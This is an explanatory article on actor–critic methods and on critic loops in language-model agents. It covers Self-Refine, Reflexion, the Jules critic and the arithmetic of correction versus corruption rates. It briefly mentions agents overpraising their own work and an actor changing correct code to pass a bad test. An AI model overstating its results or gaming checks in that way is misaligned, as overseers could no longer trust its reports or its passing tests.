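# Actor and critic roles in language-model agents: how proposing and evaluating are separated, and whether it works

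## Actor and critic in reinforcement learning and in language-model agents

In many programs built on language models, an actor proposes an answer, a piece of work or an action, and a critic judges it. The critic returns a verdict (accept, reject or a score) and often a written critique that explains what is wrong and how to fix it. The actor then revises, and the process may repeat several times. The names come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards, where actor–critic methods date back to the late 1970s and early 1980s. Language-model agents use the same division of labour, but usually without the mechanism that keeps the critic accurate in reinforcement learning.

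### Language models, agents and harnesses

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. It writes by picking a token, appending it to the text and predicting again. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards, and on its context, the text it predicts from. The context holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or results added to it, and it is the model's only record of what it did earlier.

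*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes agents as typically "just LLMs [large language models] using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". A tool is anything the model can use by writing a request, such as a search engine, a file editor or a program that runs code. For example, a coding agent reads a bug report, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the failures and edits again. The guide calls a system an agent only if the model chooses its own next step, and a workflow if ordinary code sets the order of the calls. Actors and critics appear in both kinds of system.

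The model cannot run this loop by itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines a harness as the loop that calls the model, handles its tool calls and determines when to stop. When there are two models, or one model in two roles, the harness also passes text between them, so whoever writes the harness decides what the critic reads.

That choice matters because a context can accumulate a long history. Anthropic describes two ways to handle a context that fills up in its account of a harness for coding jobs that last hours. Compaction summarises the earlier conversation in place, and the same agent continues with the shortened history. A reset clears the context and starts a new agent, which gets only a structured note on the state of the work and the next steps. A critic can likewise read the work in the conversation that produced it or in a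 fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains the work but not the earlier exchange.

### The actor–critic method

In reinforcement learning, an agent finds itself in a state s, takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all later rewards, with distant ones counting for less:

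G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. (In later sections the same letter stands for something unrelated, the corruption rate: the share of initially right outputs that critique and revision make wrong.)

The most direct way to improve a policy is to play an episode to its end, then make every action in it more likely if the return was high or less likely if it was low. This works, but it is slow because the agent learns nothing until the episode ends, and because the return of a long episode depends on dozens of actions and a lot of luck, which makes it a noisy measure of any one action.

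An actor–critic method adds a learned value function V, which predicts the return from a given state onward. The policy is the actor and V is the critic. After each action the critic compares its earlier prediction with what it can now predict:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The action becomes more likely if δ is positive, meaning things went better than expected, and less likely if δ is negative. The same δ corrects the critic by moving V(s) towards r + γV(s′).

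For example, a puzzle gives a reward of 1 when solved and 0 before then, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The critic estimates the current state's value as V(s) = 0.50. The actor can move left or right, each with probability 0.5, and it moves left. The move earns no reward, but the critic estimates the new state's value as V(s′) = 0.80. The temporal-difference error is therefore δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.22. With a step size of 0.1, the critic raises V(s) from 0.50 to 0.522. The actor stores a preference for each move, both starting at 0, and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. With a step size of 1, the preference for left rises by 0.22 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.11 and the preference for right falls by the same amount, which raises the probability of moving left to about 55.5%. If the critic had valued the new state at only 0.40, δ would have been −0.14 and the probability of moving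 left would have fallen to about 46.5%.

The actor has learned here before any reward arrived, but it learned from an estimate. If 0.80 was wrong, the actor may have moved in the wrong direction. Real rewards eventually limit the damage, because each one moves the critic's predictions closer to the actual results.

The standard actor-critic method is on-policy, meaning that the actor and critic learn from actions the current policy has just taken. Off-policy methods learn from actions that came from elsewhere, such as an older version of the policy. In work on language-model critics, a judgment is called on-policy in a related sense when a model judges output it has just produced, and off-policy when the output came from another source.

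### Value critics in the training of language models

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, maps the terms of reinforcement learning directly onto language models. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually comes only at the end, for instance when a program checks the final answer, and γ is commonly 1. With no discount and no reward along the way, δ reduces to V(s′) − V(s), the change in expected success due to the new text.

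Large-scale use of the method on language models began in 2022 with InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with an actor–critic algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization). Most developers have since dropped the critic, and Yang and colleagues find that critic-free methods now dominate. The best-known of these is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several complete answers to one problem and credits each with its reward minus the group's average. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and one answer in four is right, the right one gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25 each. Every token in an answer receives the same credit, so an error in the last line of a proof also lowers the credit given to the sound reasoning above it.

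A sufficiently accurate value critic could tell the good lines from the bad one. Researchers have mostly assumed that critics are not accurate enough, according to *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026). Several methods from 2026 have brought a critic back, but mainly as a baseline to subtract from the final reward, so the model must still finish every answer.

Their own method, AC2, relies on the critic for more than that. It cuts an earlier attempt at a random point and has the model write 16 continuations of at most 10,000 tokens each, whereas a full attempt may run to 50,000. The critic scores the state each continuation has reached, and a continuation's credit is its score minus the group's average. The critic is the same model as the actor, prompted with the problem, the partial solution and, if an earlier attempt found one, a correct solution. It answers with a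 value between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1.

The method uses these scores only on problems the model has solved at least once and for which the critic's recent predictions were close to the actual results. Even on these problems, it runs a quarter of the groups to completion to check whether the critic is still accurate.

Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a small open model, on roughly 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others. AC2 reached a peak mean score of 20.57%, against 18.50% for GRPO, and passed GRPO's peak using 2.5 times less computation to generate text. The problem-by-problem check on the critic seems to have been essential. A variant that relied on the critic for every problem once its average error was low fell from 13.56% at training step 30 to 13.10% at step 40, while a comparable run that kept the check scored 15.33%. A gain of two percentage points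 on 60 problems, with one small model, is modest evidence for returning to value critics. The method also needs repeated passes over the same problems, which its developers call its largest limitation.

### What carries over to agents

Most agents that use a critic do so without any training. One example is Google's coding agent Jules, which its developers Korevec, Hassen and Zhang (2025) describe in *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally*. Jules writes a change to the code, and a critic then reviews the change and its description in a single pass. The critic flags problems but does not fix them. Jules revises, and the critic can review the change again until it has nothing left to flag. The developers write that this pattern of proposing and then evaluating is the same as in reinforcement learning, except that the feedback influences the current state and the next steps instead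 of updating learning parameters.

If the state is everything the model has read and written so far, then adding a critique to the context changes the state but not the policy. The actor keeps the same weights and continues from a different text. The effect ends with the conversation unless the harness saves the critique and puts it into a later context.

The critic's output is different too. A δ of −0.14 carries no information about what was wrong with the move, whereas a critique can identify the specific fault, such as a change that compiles but silently drops a required field, an example given by Korevec and colleagues. On the other hand, δ enters the actor's update by a fixed rule, while a critique helps only if it is right and the actor understands it and acts on it. V is a forecast of how things will turn out if the actor carries on as it does now, but an agent's critic more often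 checks a finished piece of work against a list of requirements.

The biggest loss is the automatic correction of the critic. In reinforcement learning, every δ adjusts V as well as the policy. In an agent, if the critic approves a broken patch, nothing inside the loop makes it less likely to approve the next one. Developers can train critics in advance to write better critiques, but otherwise a person has to correct them by hand. Prithvi Rajasekaran, whom InfoQ (2026) identifies as an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs, did this for the coding harness mentioned above. According to Anthropic, this meant reading the critic's logs, looking for judgments that differed from the developer's own, and rewriting the critic's prompt. It took several rounds before the grading looked reasonable.

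### Other names for the same arrangement

Few developers use the words "actor" and "critic". Anthropic's 2024 guide describes an "evaluator-optimizer" workflow, in which one model call generates a response and another evaluates it in a loop. The later coding harness has a "generator" and an "evaluator". Those names allude to generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks in which one produces, for example, images and the other learns to tell them from real ones. Both networks learn, as the actor and critic do in reinforcement learning, whereas the harness's generator and evaluator do not.

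"Reflection" usually means that a model criticises and revises its own output. A "verifier" decides whether an answer is correct. It may be another model or an ordinary program, such as a test suite or a proof checker. A "judge" is a language model that grades outputs. Its grade may go into a table of results or serve as a reward in training, so a judge need not send anything back to the actor.

### Separate roles, separate contexts, separate models

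None of these names tells a reader how much the critic shares with the actor. "A separate critic" can mean any of the following:

- **Separate roles**: two prompts, one asking for the work and another asking for a judgment of it. An example that accompanies Anthropic's guide, as Willison describes it, pairs a prompt that generates code with a prompt that reviews it.
- **Separate contexts**: two conversations, so that the critic does not read the actor's reasoning unless the harness passes it on.
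- **Separate models**: different weights, whether from another company or from further training of the same model.

These can occur in almost any combination.

| Arrangement | Prompt | Conversation | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model answers and is then told to check its answer | different | same | same |
| A new conversation with the same model reviews the answer | different | different | same |
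| Another model reads the whole conversation and comments | different | same | different |
| Another model sees only the finished answer | different | different | different |

AC2 uses two of these combinations. Its value critic has the actor's weights but its own prompt, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, grades the finished proofs.

Each separation might help for a different reason. A new prompt changes only the task. A new conversation removes the reasoning that led the actor to its answer, which may include whatever made a mistake look convincing. A critic with different weights may not share the actor's gaps in knowledge, though two models trained on much the same text could well have the same gaps.

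In working systems, several of these things often change together. Anthropic calls separating the agent that does the work from the agent that judges it "a strong lever" against agents' tendency to overpraise their own work. In the first version of its coding harness, both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, so they had the same weights. But the evaluator had its own prompt, tuned over several rounds to make it sceptical. It also exchanged files with the generator and used a browser to click through the running application. The two agents agreed before each stage on what would count as done, so the evaluator's view of the work was not entirely fresh. Any of these factors could account for the improvement, and the harness was not built to separate their effects.

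## How the loop of proposal, critique and revision is built

Most agents with a critic run some version of one short program:

```
proposal = actor(task)
repeat at most k times:
    verdict, critique = critic(inputs chosen by the harness)
    if verdict is "accept": stop
    proposal = actor(task, proposal, critique)
return proposal
```

Here `actor` and `critic` are calls to a language model, possibly the same one, and the rest is ordinary code. After the initial proposal, each full round is one critique followed by one revision, so k full rounds take 1 + 2k model calls in total. If the critic accepts the proposal in round j, the loop ends after 2j calls. If the critic never accepts, the program returns the last revision without checking it. Checking that revision too would raise the maximum to 2k + 2 calls.

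The number of calls is only a rough measure of how much computation the loop uses, because later calls often have longer inputs. Suppose each draft is 1,000 tokens long and each critique is 200. If the actor reads only the latest draft and critique before each revision, it reads 4,800 tokens of earlier work over four rounds. If it reads the whole history each time, the total is 12,000. An actor that is itself an agent that searches, edits and runs tests may also need dozens of calls to produce a single proposal.

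### A refund in two rounds

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop that her new headphones have a dead left earbud and asks for her money back. The shop's agent looks up the order, which was delivered 12 days ago and contains the headphones for €89 and a carrying case for €45. The shop's policy allows refunds for faulty items within 30 days of delivery. The agent then prepares a tool call that would refund €134 to the customer's bank card.

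Before running the call, the harness sends the critic the policy, the conversation, the order record and the proposed call. The critic rejects the call and explains that the customer complained only about the headphones, so the amount should be €89. It raises no objection to the deadline. The harness adds this critique to the actor's context, and the actor proposes a new call for €89. The critic checks the new call against the same records and accepts it, and the harness issues the refund.

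This took four model calls instead of the one an agent without a critic would have needed, and it saved the shop €45. It worked because whoever built the harness gave the critic the order record, had it state the right amount in its critique, and made the harness wait for its verdict.

### Four places for the critic

The critic in the refund example runs immediately before an action. Critics also commonly run at three other points, each of which requires different inputs and outputs.

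| Place | What the critic reads | What it returns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | the history so far, the rules and the proposed action | approval or an objection | the harness runs the action, or the actor revises it |
| After a draft | the task and the draft | a critique, sometimes with scores | the actor rewrites the draft |
| After a failed attempt | the record of the attempt, its result and earlier lessons | a written lesson | the actor starts the task again with the lesson in its context |
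| Over several candidates | the task and all the candidates | a choice, a ranking or scores | the harness uses the winner |

A critic that checks an action before it is taken is most useful when the action is hard to undo. Once the €134 has left the shop's account, a critic can only report the mistake. But checking beforehand means judging the action by its likely effects. It also delays every action checked, so Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*, have the critic in their customer-service agent check only actions that change the system's records, such as cancelling a flight.

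### After a draft: Self-Refine

Texts and programs usually do no harm until somebody uses them, so the critic can wait for a complete draft. An early example is Self-Refine, from 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave a single model three prompts: one for writing a draft, one for criticising it and one for revising it. If x is the task, y₀ the first draft and f₀ the first critique, each round has two steps:

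fₜ = M(critique prompt, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The same model, M, plays both roles. As critic, it reads the task and the latest draft. As actor, it also reads every earlier draft and critique, which is meant to keep it from repeating mistakes. The loop stopped when the draft met a criterion set for the task, or after four iterations. By the count above, four iterations take nine calls, or ten if the model also critiques the final draft, as it does in the published pseudocode.

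Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most of the improvement came early. When the task was to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given concepts, the average score over the three models rose from 29.0 for the first draft to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 after one, two and three rounds. When the task was to make a program faster, the average rose from 22.0 to 27.0, 27.9 and 28.8.

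The biggest gains were on tasks where judges chose between outputs. With GPT-4, judges preferred the refined dialogue reply 74.6% of the time and the unrefined one 25.4%. The loop barely helped on mathematics problems, where GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. The loop can only repair errors that the critic finds, and here the critic could not find them. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on a solution was that everything looked good. It is much easier to notice that a sentence lacks a required word than to spot one wrong step in a plausible calculation.

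### After a failed attempt: Reflexion

In longer tasks, an error may become apparent only after the whole attempt has failed. Reflexion, another system from 2023, runs the critic at that point and uses its critique to guide a new attempt rather than to revise the old one.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the critic's work between two components. An evaluator decides whether the actor's attempt succeeded. It can be a language model, a hand-written rule or a set of tests. After a failure, a self-reflection model reads the record of the attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently. The harness stores this lesson, resets the environment and starts the actor again with the lesson in its context. The memory usually holds one to three lessons, because the models of the time could read only a limited amount of text.

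In one example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up a mug from desk 1, which also has a lamp, but then goes to desk 2 and tries unsuccessfully to use a lamp there. Afterwards, it writes down the lesson that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. Its second attempt succeeds.

The evaluator in the main ALFWorld test was a simple rule that stopped an attempt if the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times in a row or took more than 30 actions. With this rule and GPT-3 as the model, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive trials. An agent that restarted under the same rule but wrote no lessons stopped improving after six or seven trials, so the benefit did not come from the extra attempts alone.

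The lessons did not help in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a suitable product. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the agent showed no improvement and wrote no useful lessons. They concluded that Reflexion struggles when a task demands a lot of exploration. A lesson such as "the lamp is on desk 1" is easy to apply, but it is harder to write a useful one about a search that failed for no obvious reason.

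Some of the results also depend on an unusually good evaluator. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the agent with GPT-4 and a search tool improved from 39% to 51% correct. But between attempts, the harness compared each answer with the known correct one and sent back only the wrong answers, so the agent could never change a right answer to a wrong one. An agent in real use has no answer key, so it could make that mistake.

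The models behind both 2023 systems are long out of date, and their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the designs are still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (October 2026) includes a Reflexion agent whose memory holds at most three lessons. Unlike the original, it runs the evaluator after each action.

### Over several candidates

A critic can also choose among several complete proposals without asking for revisions. For N candidates, this takes N + 1 calls if the critic compares them all at once and 2N if it scores them one at a time. The critic can also be a program instead of a model. Shinn and colleagues describe an earlier system, CodeT, in which a model writes several versions of a function and a set of tests, and the harness scores each version by running the tests.

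A critic that only selects among candidates cannot correct them. If the refund agent proposes five calls and all of them are for the wrong amount, €134, even a perfect critic can only pick a wrong one. But selection leaves a correct candidate unchanged, whereas revision might introduce an error. Ranking is easiest when the options are few and clear-cut, as in ALFWorld. In a conversation with a customer, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the actor can write anything, so there is no short list to rank.

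A loop can both revise drafts and select among them. In Self-Refine's acronym task, a revision often improved one quality of an acronym and worsened another, so later drafts were not always better. The critic therefore scored each draft on several qualities, and the system could use the scores to select an earlier draft.

### What the critic sees

A critic that reads only the finished work can judge its quality but often cannot tell whether it is what the task required. For example, a tool call that refunds €134 looks normal by itself. The critic needs the customer's request and the order record to notice an error, and the policy to know whether the customer is entitled to a refund at all.

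The actor and critic can't easily tell when they are missing information. Suppose the customer in the example had paid €30 of the price with a gift card, and the policy required the shop to return that part to the gift card. If the harness does not pass on the payment record, the critic will wrongly accept a refund of €89 to the bank card, although its verdict is reasonable given what it has read. A second critic with the same inputs would not help, because it would also lack the payment record.

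Whether to include the actor's reasoning is a harder choice. The reasoning may contain something the critic needs, such as a supervisor's approval of an exception to the 30-day limit, but it may also mislead the critic. Madaan and colleagues attribute the weak results in mathematics partly to the fact that reasoning that looks consistent can deceive a model into finding no fault. One compromise is to pass on the facts the actor relied on, such as the supervisor's message, and leave out the actor's argument.

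### The form of the verdict

Many harnesses require the critic to return both comments and a verdict. The comments describe what the actor should change, but ordinary code may not be able to determine from them whether the critic has approved the work. The verdict gives that decision in a form the code can act on, such as "accept" or a score above some threshold.

A rubric is a list of criteria with a grade for each, which puts it between a score and free text. A rubric for the refund might grade the amount, the recipient and the deadline separately. The critic then has to check every item, but may pay little attention to anything not on the list. The actor and critic can also agree on the criteria beforehand, as they do in Anthropic's coding harness.

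The wording of a critique can matter a good deal. Madaan and colleagues compared specific advice, such as avoiding repeated calculations in a loop, with generic advice, such as improving the code's efficiency, and with no advice. When reversing the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific advice, 31.2 with generic advice and 0 with none. On code optimisation, the corresponding scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Presumably a model asked to speed up a program can guess what to do without much help.

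Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 difficult programming problems in Rust. It solved 60% on the first try. It still solved 60% when it could run its own tests and revise its code without first writing an explanation of the failure. When it wrote the explanation before revising, it solved 68%. The difference is only four problems, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that an actor can know its program is wrong without knowing how to fix it.

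The prompt can also bias the critic's verdict. Andrew Ng's letter *Agentic Design Patterns Part 2, Reflection* includes a sample prompt that instructs a model to check code for correctness, style and efficiency and to give constructive criticism. This is sensible for a first draft, but the prompt has no explicit option to answer that the code is fine. In a loop that runs until the critic approves the code, this could lead to repeated unnecessary revisions.

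### When to call the critic and who decides

Checking every step is slow and expensive. Checking only important actions is cheaper, but the rule for choosing them can miss some. Suppose the refund agent miscounts the days and tells the customer that she is too late for a refund. This answer involves no tool call, so a harness that calls the critic only before refunds will never check it, and the customer will not get the money she is owed.

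The harness must also specify what happens when actor and critic disagree. In the system of Jiang and colleagues, the actor makes the final decision. It reads the critique and revises its action, which then runs without another check. This keeps the delay short and lets the actor overrule a mistaken critic, but the actor can also ignore a correct objection, or fix the amount and get the recipient wrong. If every action instead needs the critic's approval, a critic that misreads the policy can block a valid refund forever. Limiting the number of rounds and then handing the decision to a person avoids this deadlock but takes up that person's time.

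### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. Another is to stop when the critic accepts the output. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also mentions stopping when the output's quality no longer changes much.

A fixed number of rounds is risky when the first answer is already right. Shinn and colleagues showed this by removing the tests from their Rust agent. The agent still reflected and revised, but it could not stop early because it could not tell when a program worked. Its score fell to 52%, below the 60% that GPT-4 reached without a loop. They attributed this to harmful edits made in unnecessary rounds.

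Stopping on acceptance avoids such edits only if the critic's acceptances are reliable. Reflexion's programming agent wrote up to six tests for each problem and submitted its program once they all passed. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, only 1.4% of the programs that passed these tests were actually wrong, and the loop raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed were wrong, and the score fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. (These percentages are shares of the accepted programs. The false acceptance rate, by contrast, is the share of wrong programs that the critic accepts.)

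The rejections were even less reliable. In 59% of cases where a program failed the agent's tests on MBPP, the program was correct and the tests were wrong. Shinn and colleagues consider this error less serious than a wrong acceptance, which ends the loop at once, because the actor may recognise a bad test and keep its code. That is true as long as the actor doesn't change correct code to pass a bad test.

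### Jules, a critic in a product

According to Google's *Changelog* (2025), Google added a critic to Jules, its coding agent, on 8 August 2025, less than three months after releasing Jules. The critic reviews the draft once it is written, and the loop ends when the critic accepts it.

Korevec and colleagues give examples of what the critic should catch, such as a change that passes every test but fails on inputs the tests do not cover, or a correct but needlessly slow algorithm, which tests also often miss. The critic has no reference solution, so it must judge the change from the code and the task. The first version could not run code or search for information. Its developers hoped to add these abilities later, and to call the critic after parts of a task or before planning.

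In September 2025, Google announced in *Improved Jules Critic* (2025) that the Jules critic now took more context into account and that users could watch its analysis as it worked. In January 2026, Google added a second critic for plans that no human is going to approve. Before Jules runs any code, this critic reviews and refines the plan (*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans*, 2026).

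Google credits this planning critic with a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. That figure is hard to interpret because the announcement does not give the number of tasks, the failure rate before the change or the method of comparison. It is also unclear whether the reduction is relative or in percentage points. If Jules had previously failed at 20% of its tasks, the new failure rate would be 18.1% in the first case and 10.5% in the second. Google's announcements contain no measurements for the original code critic. Google's *Measuring What Matters with Jules* tested the agent on 705 bugs from the company's own codebases, but it measured how well Jules identifies problems worth a developer's attention, not what the critic contributes.

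Google is closing Jules and folding it into its Antigravity platform, according to Europa Press' *Google anuncia el cierre de su agente de codificación Jules* (2026), so better figures may never appear. TechRadar's *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* reports that many of Jules' tools will continue in Antigravity.

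## When a critic raises the success rate: corrections against corruptions

Critique and revision make some wrong outputs right and some right outputs wrong, and a single figure such as Google's 9.5% for the Jules planning critic gives only the net result. A small net gain can come from a critic that rarely changes anything, or from one that corrects many outputs and corrupts almost as many. These two critics would behave very differently with a better actor or on easier tasks.

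To tell them apart, a developer scores the same tasks twice by the same rule, before the critique and after the revision. The baseline success rate p0 is the share of outputs that were right to begin with. The correction rate c is the share of wrong outputs that became right, and the corruption rate γ is the share of right outputs that became wrong. The outputs that are right afterwards are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the revision repaired:

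p1 = p0(1 − γ) + (1 − p0)c

Subtracting p0 from both sides gives the change in the success rate:

p1 − p0 = (1 − p0)c − p0γ

The first term is the share of all tasks gained, and the second is the share lost. The formula is simple arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any set of tasks where both changes have been counted. It becomes a prediction only when someone applies the rates from one set of tasks to another.

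Suppose a critic corrects 30% of wrong outputs (c = 0.30) and corrupts 5% of right ones (γ = 0.05), and the agent faces 1,000 tasks. If the actor alone gets 800 right, the critic corrects 60 of the 200 wrong outputs and corrupts 40 of the 800 right ones, a gain of 2 percentage points. If a better actor gets 900 right, the same critic has fewer wrong outputs to correct and more right ones to corrupt. It corrects 30 and corrupts 45, a loss of 1.5 points.

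### The break-even condition

The critic raises the success rate if (1 − p0)c is larger than p0γ, which means

c > γ · p0/(1 − p0)

The factor p0/(1 − p0) climbs steeply as the actor improves:

| Baseline p0 | p0/(1 − p0) | Correction rate needed if γ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 0.95 |

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that if the actor is right 95% of the time, a critic that corrupts more than one in 19 right outputs lowers the success rate, even if it corrects every wrong one. Zhang (2026) derives the same equation in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* and calls this a base-rate effect. A developer who upgrades the actor but keeps the old critic should therefore measure the critic again.

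Before-and-after scores are not enough to work out how many wrong answers a model corrected and how many right ones it corrupted. GPT-4 solved eight fewer of 200 maths problems after self-correction. Reitich calculates that it could have corrected none of its 9 initial errors and corrupted 8 right answers, corrected all 9 and corrupted 17, or anything in between.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, do report both kinds of change for several newer models, each of which reviewed and revised its own answers without outside information. One of their tests was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula and can check a solution by substituting them. Another was BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Dividing their published shares gives these rates:

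| Model | Test | p0 | c | γ | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% | 0.74 | 0 | +17.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 78.6% | 0.68 | 0.005 | +14.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 0.20 | 0.38 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | BBEH, multiple choice | 39.0% | 0.11 | 0.08 | +3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 0.25 | 0.03 | +1.1 |

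On SAT the models almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one, presumably because they could confirm that it was right. In the third row, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than a third of its right answers on BBEH to wrong ones but lost only half a point, because it had few right answers to begin with. With the same correction and corruption rates and Gemini's baseline of 84%, the loss would be about 29 points.

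### A paired audit of 500 arithmetic problems

Reitich counted corrections and corruptions for two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again with the other model's worked solution in its context. Unlike in the usual loop, each model received a solution instead of a critique and was not told to look for errors, but corrections and corruptions are counted the same way.

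| | Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solution | Mistral, given Llama 3.2's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 419 | 173 |
| Wrong, then corrected | 32 of 81 | 263 of 327 |
| Right, then corrupted | 114 of 419 | 10 of 173 |
| Correction rate c | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Corruption rate γ | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Success rate | 83.8% → 67.4% | 34.6% → 85.2% |

Llama 3.2 was the much better solver, but the weaker model's solutions led it to wrong answers on more than a quarter of the problems it could already solve. Even if Llama had fixed all 81 of its errors, it would still have ended up with 33 fewer correct answers than it started with.

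The second column shows a gain of more than 50 points, but most of it would have been available by using Llama alone. Mistral with Llama's help got 426 problems right, seven more than the 419 Llama got by itself.

Reitich also tested an arrangement closer to a critic. Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each of 1,319 grade-school word problems, and Qwen 2.5 chose between them. Compared with always taking the first answer, Qwen's choices corrected about 12% of wrong answers and corrupted under 2% of right ones, raising the score from 71.8% to 74.0%. On a separate set of 200 problems with four candidates each, the judge strongly favoured whichever answer came first. Shuffling the candidates raised the estimated correction rate from 26% to 35% and the corruption rate from 2% to 8%. The score fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of only five problems, but the change in the rates shows how much they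 depend on details of the harness.

Reitich measured corruption alone by having a model revise programs that already worked. Llama 3.2 wrote solutions to 960 Python tasks from MBPP, and 357 passed their unit tests. Llama then revised these 357 programs. Given only the task and its own program, it broke 28. When the harness added material that Mistral had produced for the same task, Llama broke 100. The two runs used the same programs, instructions and tests, so the added material probably caused the increase.

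This test can't show whether Mistral's material was harmful overall, because it might have helped Llama repair some of the 603 programs that failed at first. By the break-even condition, Llama would have had to repair at least 100 of those programs (about 17%) with the material for the revision to be worthwhile, compared with 28 without it.

The results come from a few small open models that were already dated in 2026, mostly on arithmetic with exact answers. They are good evidence that both rates can be large, but a poor guide to their size in a current coding agent. Even within the audit, the rates did not transfer well between kinds of problem. For Mistral with Llama's solutions, rates from two batches of problems predicted the success rate on a third with an average error of 0.8 points. When Reitich changed the mix so that all the problems had the same number of nested operations, the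 average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level of nesting reduced it to 3.8.

### What repeated rounds converge to

Many harnesses send an output through several rounds. If c and γ stay the same, the success rate after each round follows from the one before it:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − γ) + (1 − pₜ)c

The rate stops changing when corrections and corruptions balance, (1 − p)c = pγ, which happens at

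p* = c/(c + γ)

For c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, p* = 0.30/0.35 = 0.857. This is also the baseline at which a single round breaks even. An actor that starts below 85.7% gains from every round and an actor that starts above it loses from every round, and both approach the same level. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − c − γ, here 0.65:

| Round | Actor starting at 80% | Actor starting at 90% |
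|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 82.0% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

So if the rates are constant and the loop revises in every round, the quality of the first draft eventually makes no difference. If something reliable protects right answers from revision, then γ = 0 and p* = 1, provided c is above zero. Reflexion's question-answering agent had this protection because its harness used the answer key.

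Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same limit in different terms. Their "confidence level" CL is the probability that a model keeps a right answer, or 1 − γ, and their "critique score" CS is c. After t rounds the success rate is

pₜ = p* − (CL − CS)ᵗ(p* − p0), with p* = CS/(1 − CL + CS)

Yang and colleagues measured p0, CL and CS from one round of self-correction, used them to predict the whole curve, and compared the prediction with five actual rounds. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, on eight question sets, with five samples per question. They report that the predicted curves fit well. When they set the initial success rate artificially high or low, the final rate came out the same, as the formula requires.

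Yang and colleagues call p* an upper bound, but it is one only for an actor that starts below it. If an actor starts above p*, the loop lowers its success rate to p*. The test was also fairly mild, since the models received the same question again with no written critique or outside information. The paper leaves multi-step reasoning tasks to later work.

### Why the rates change between rounds

The theory is best justified for a single question. If the model sees only its latest answer, its chance of correcting a wrong answer should be the same in round five as in round one. For a set of questions, c is an average over the answers that are still wrong, a group that changes from round to round.

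Suppose 100 outputs are wrong. In each round, the critic and actor have a 0.6 chance of repairing each of 50 of them, and they cannot repair the other 50. In the first round they repair 30, so c = 0.30. Only 20 of the remaining 70 wrong outputs are repairable, so the second round repairs 12, or 17%. The third repairs about 5 of 58, or 8%. Extrapolating from the first round would greatly overestimate the repairs in later rounds.

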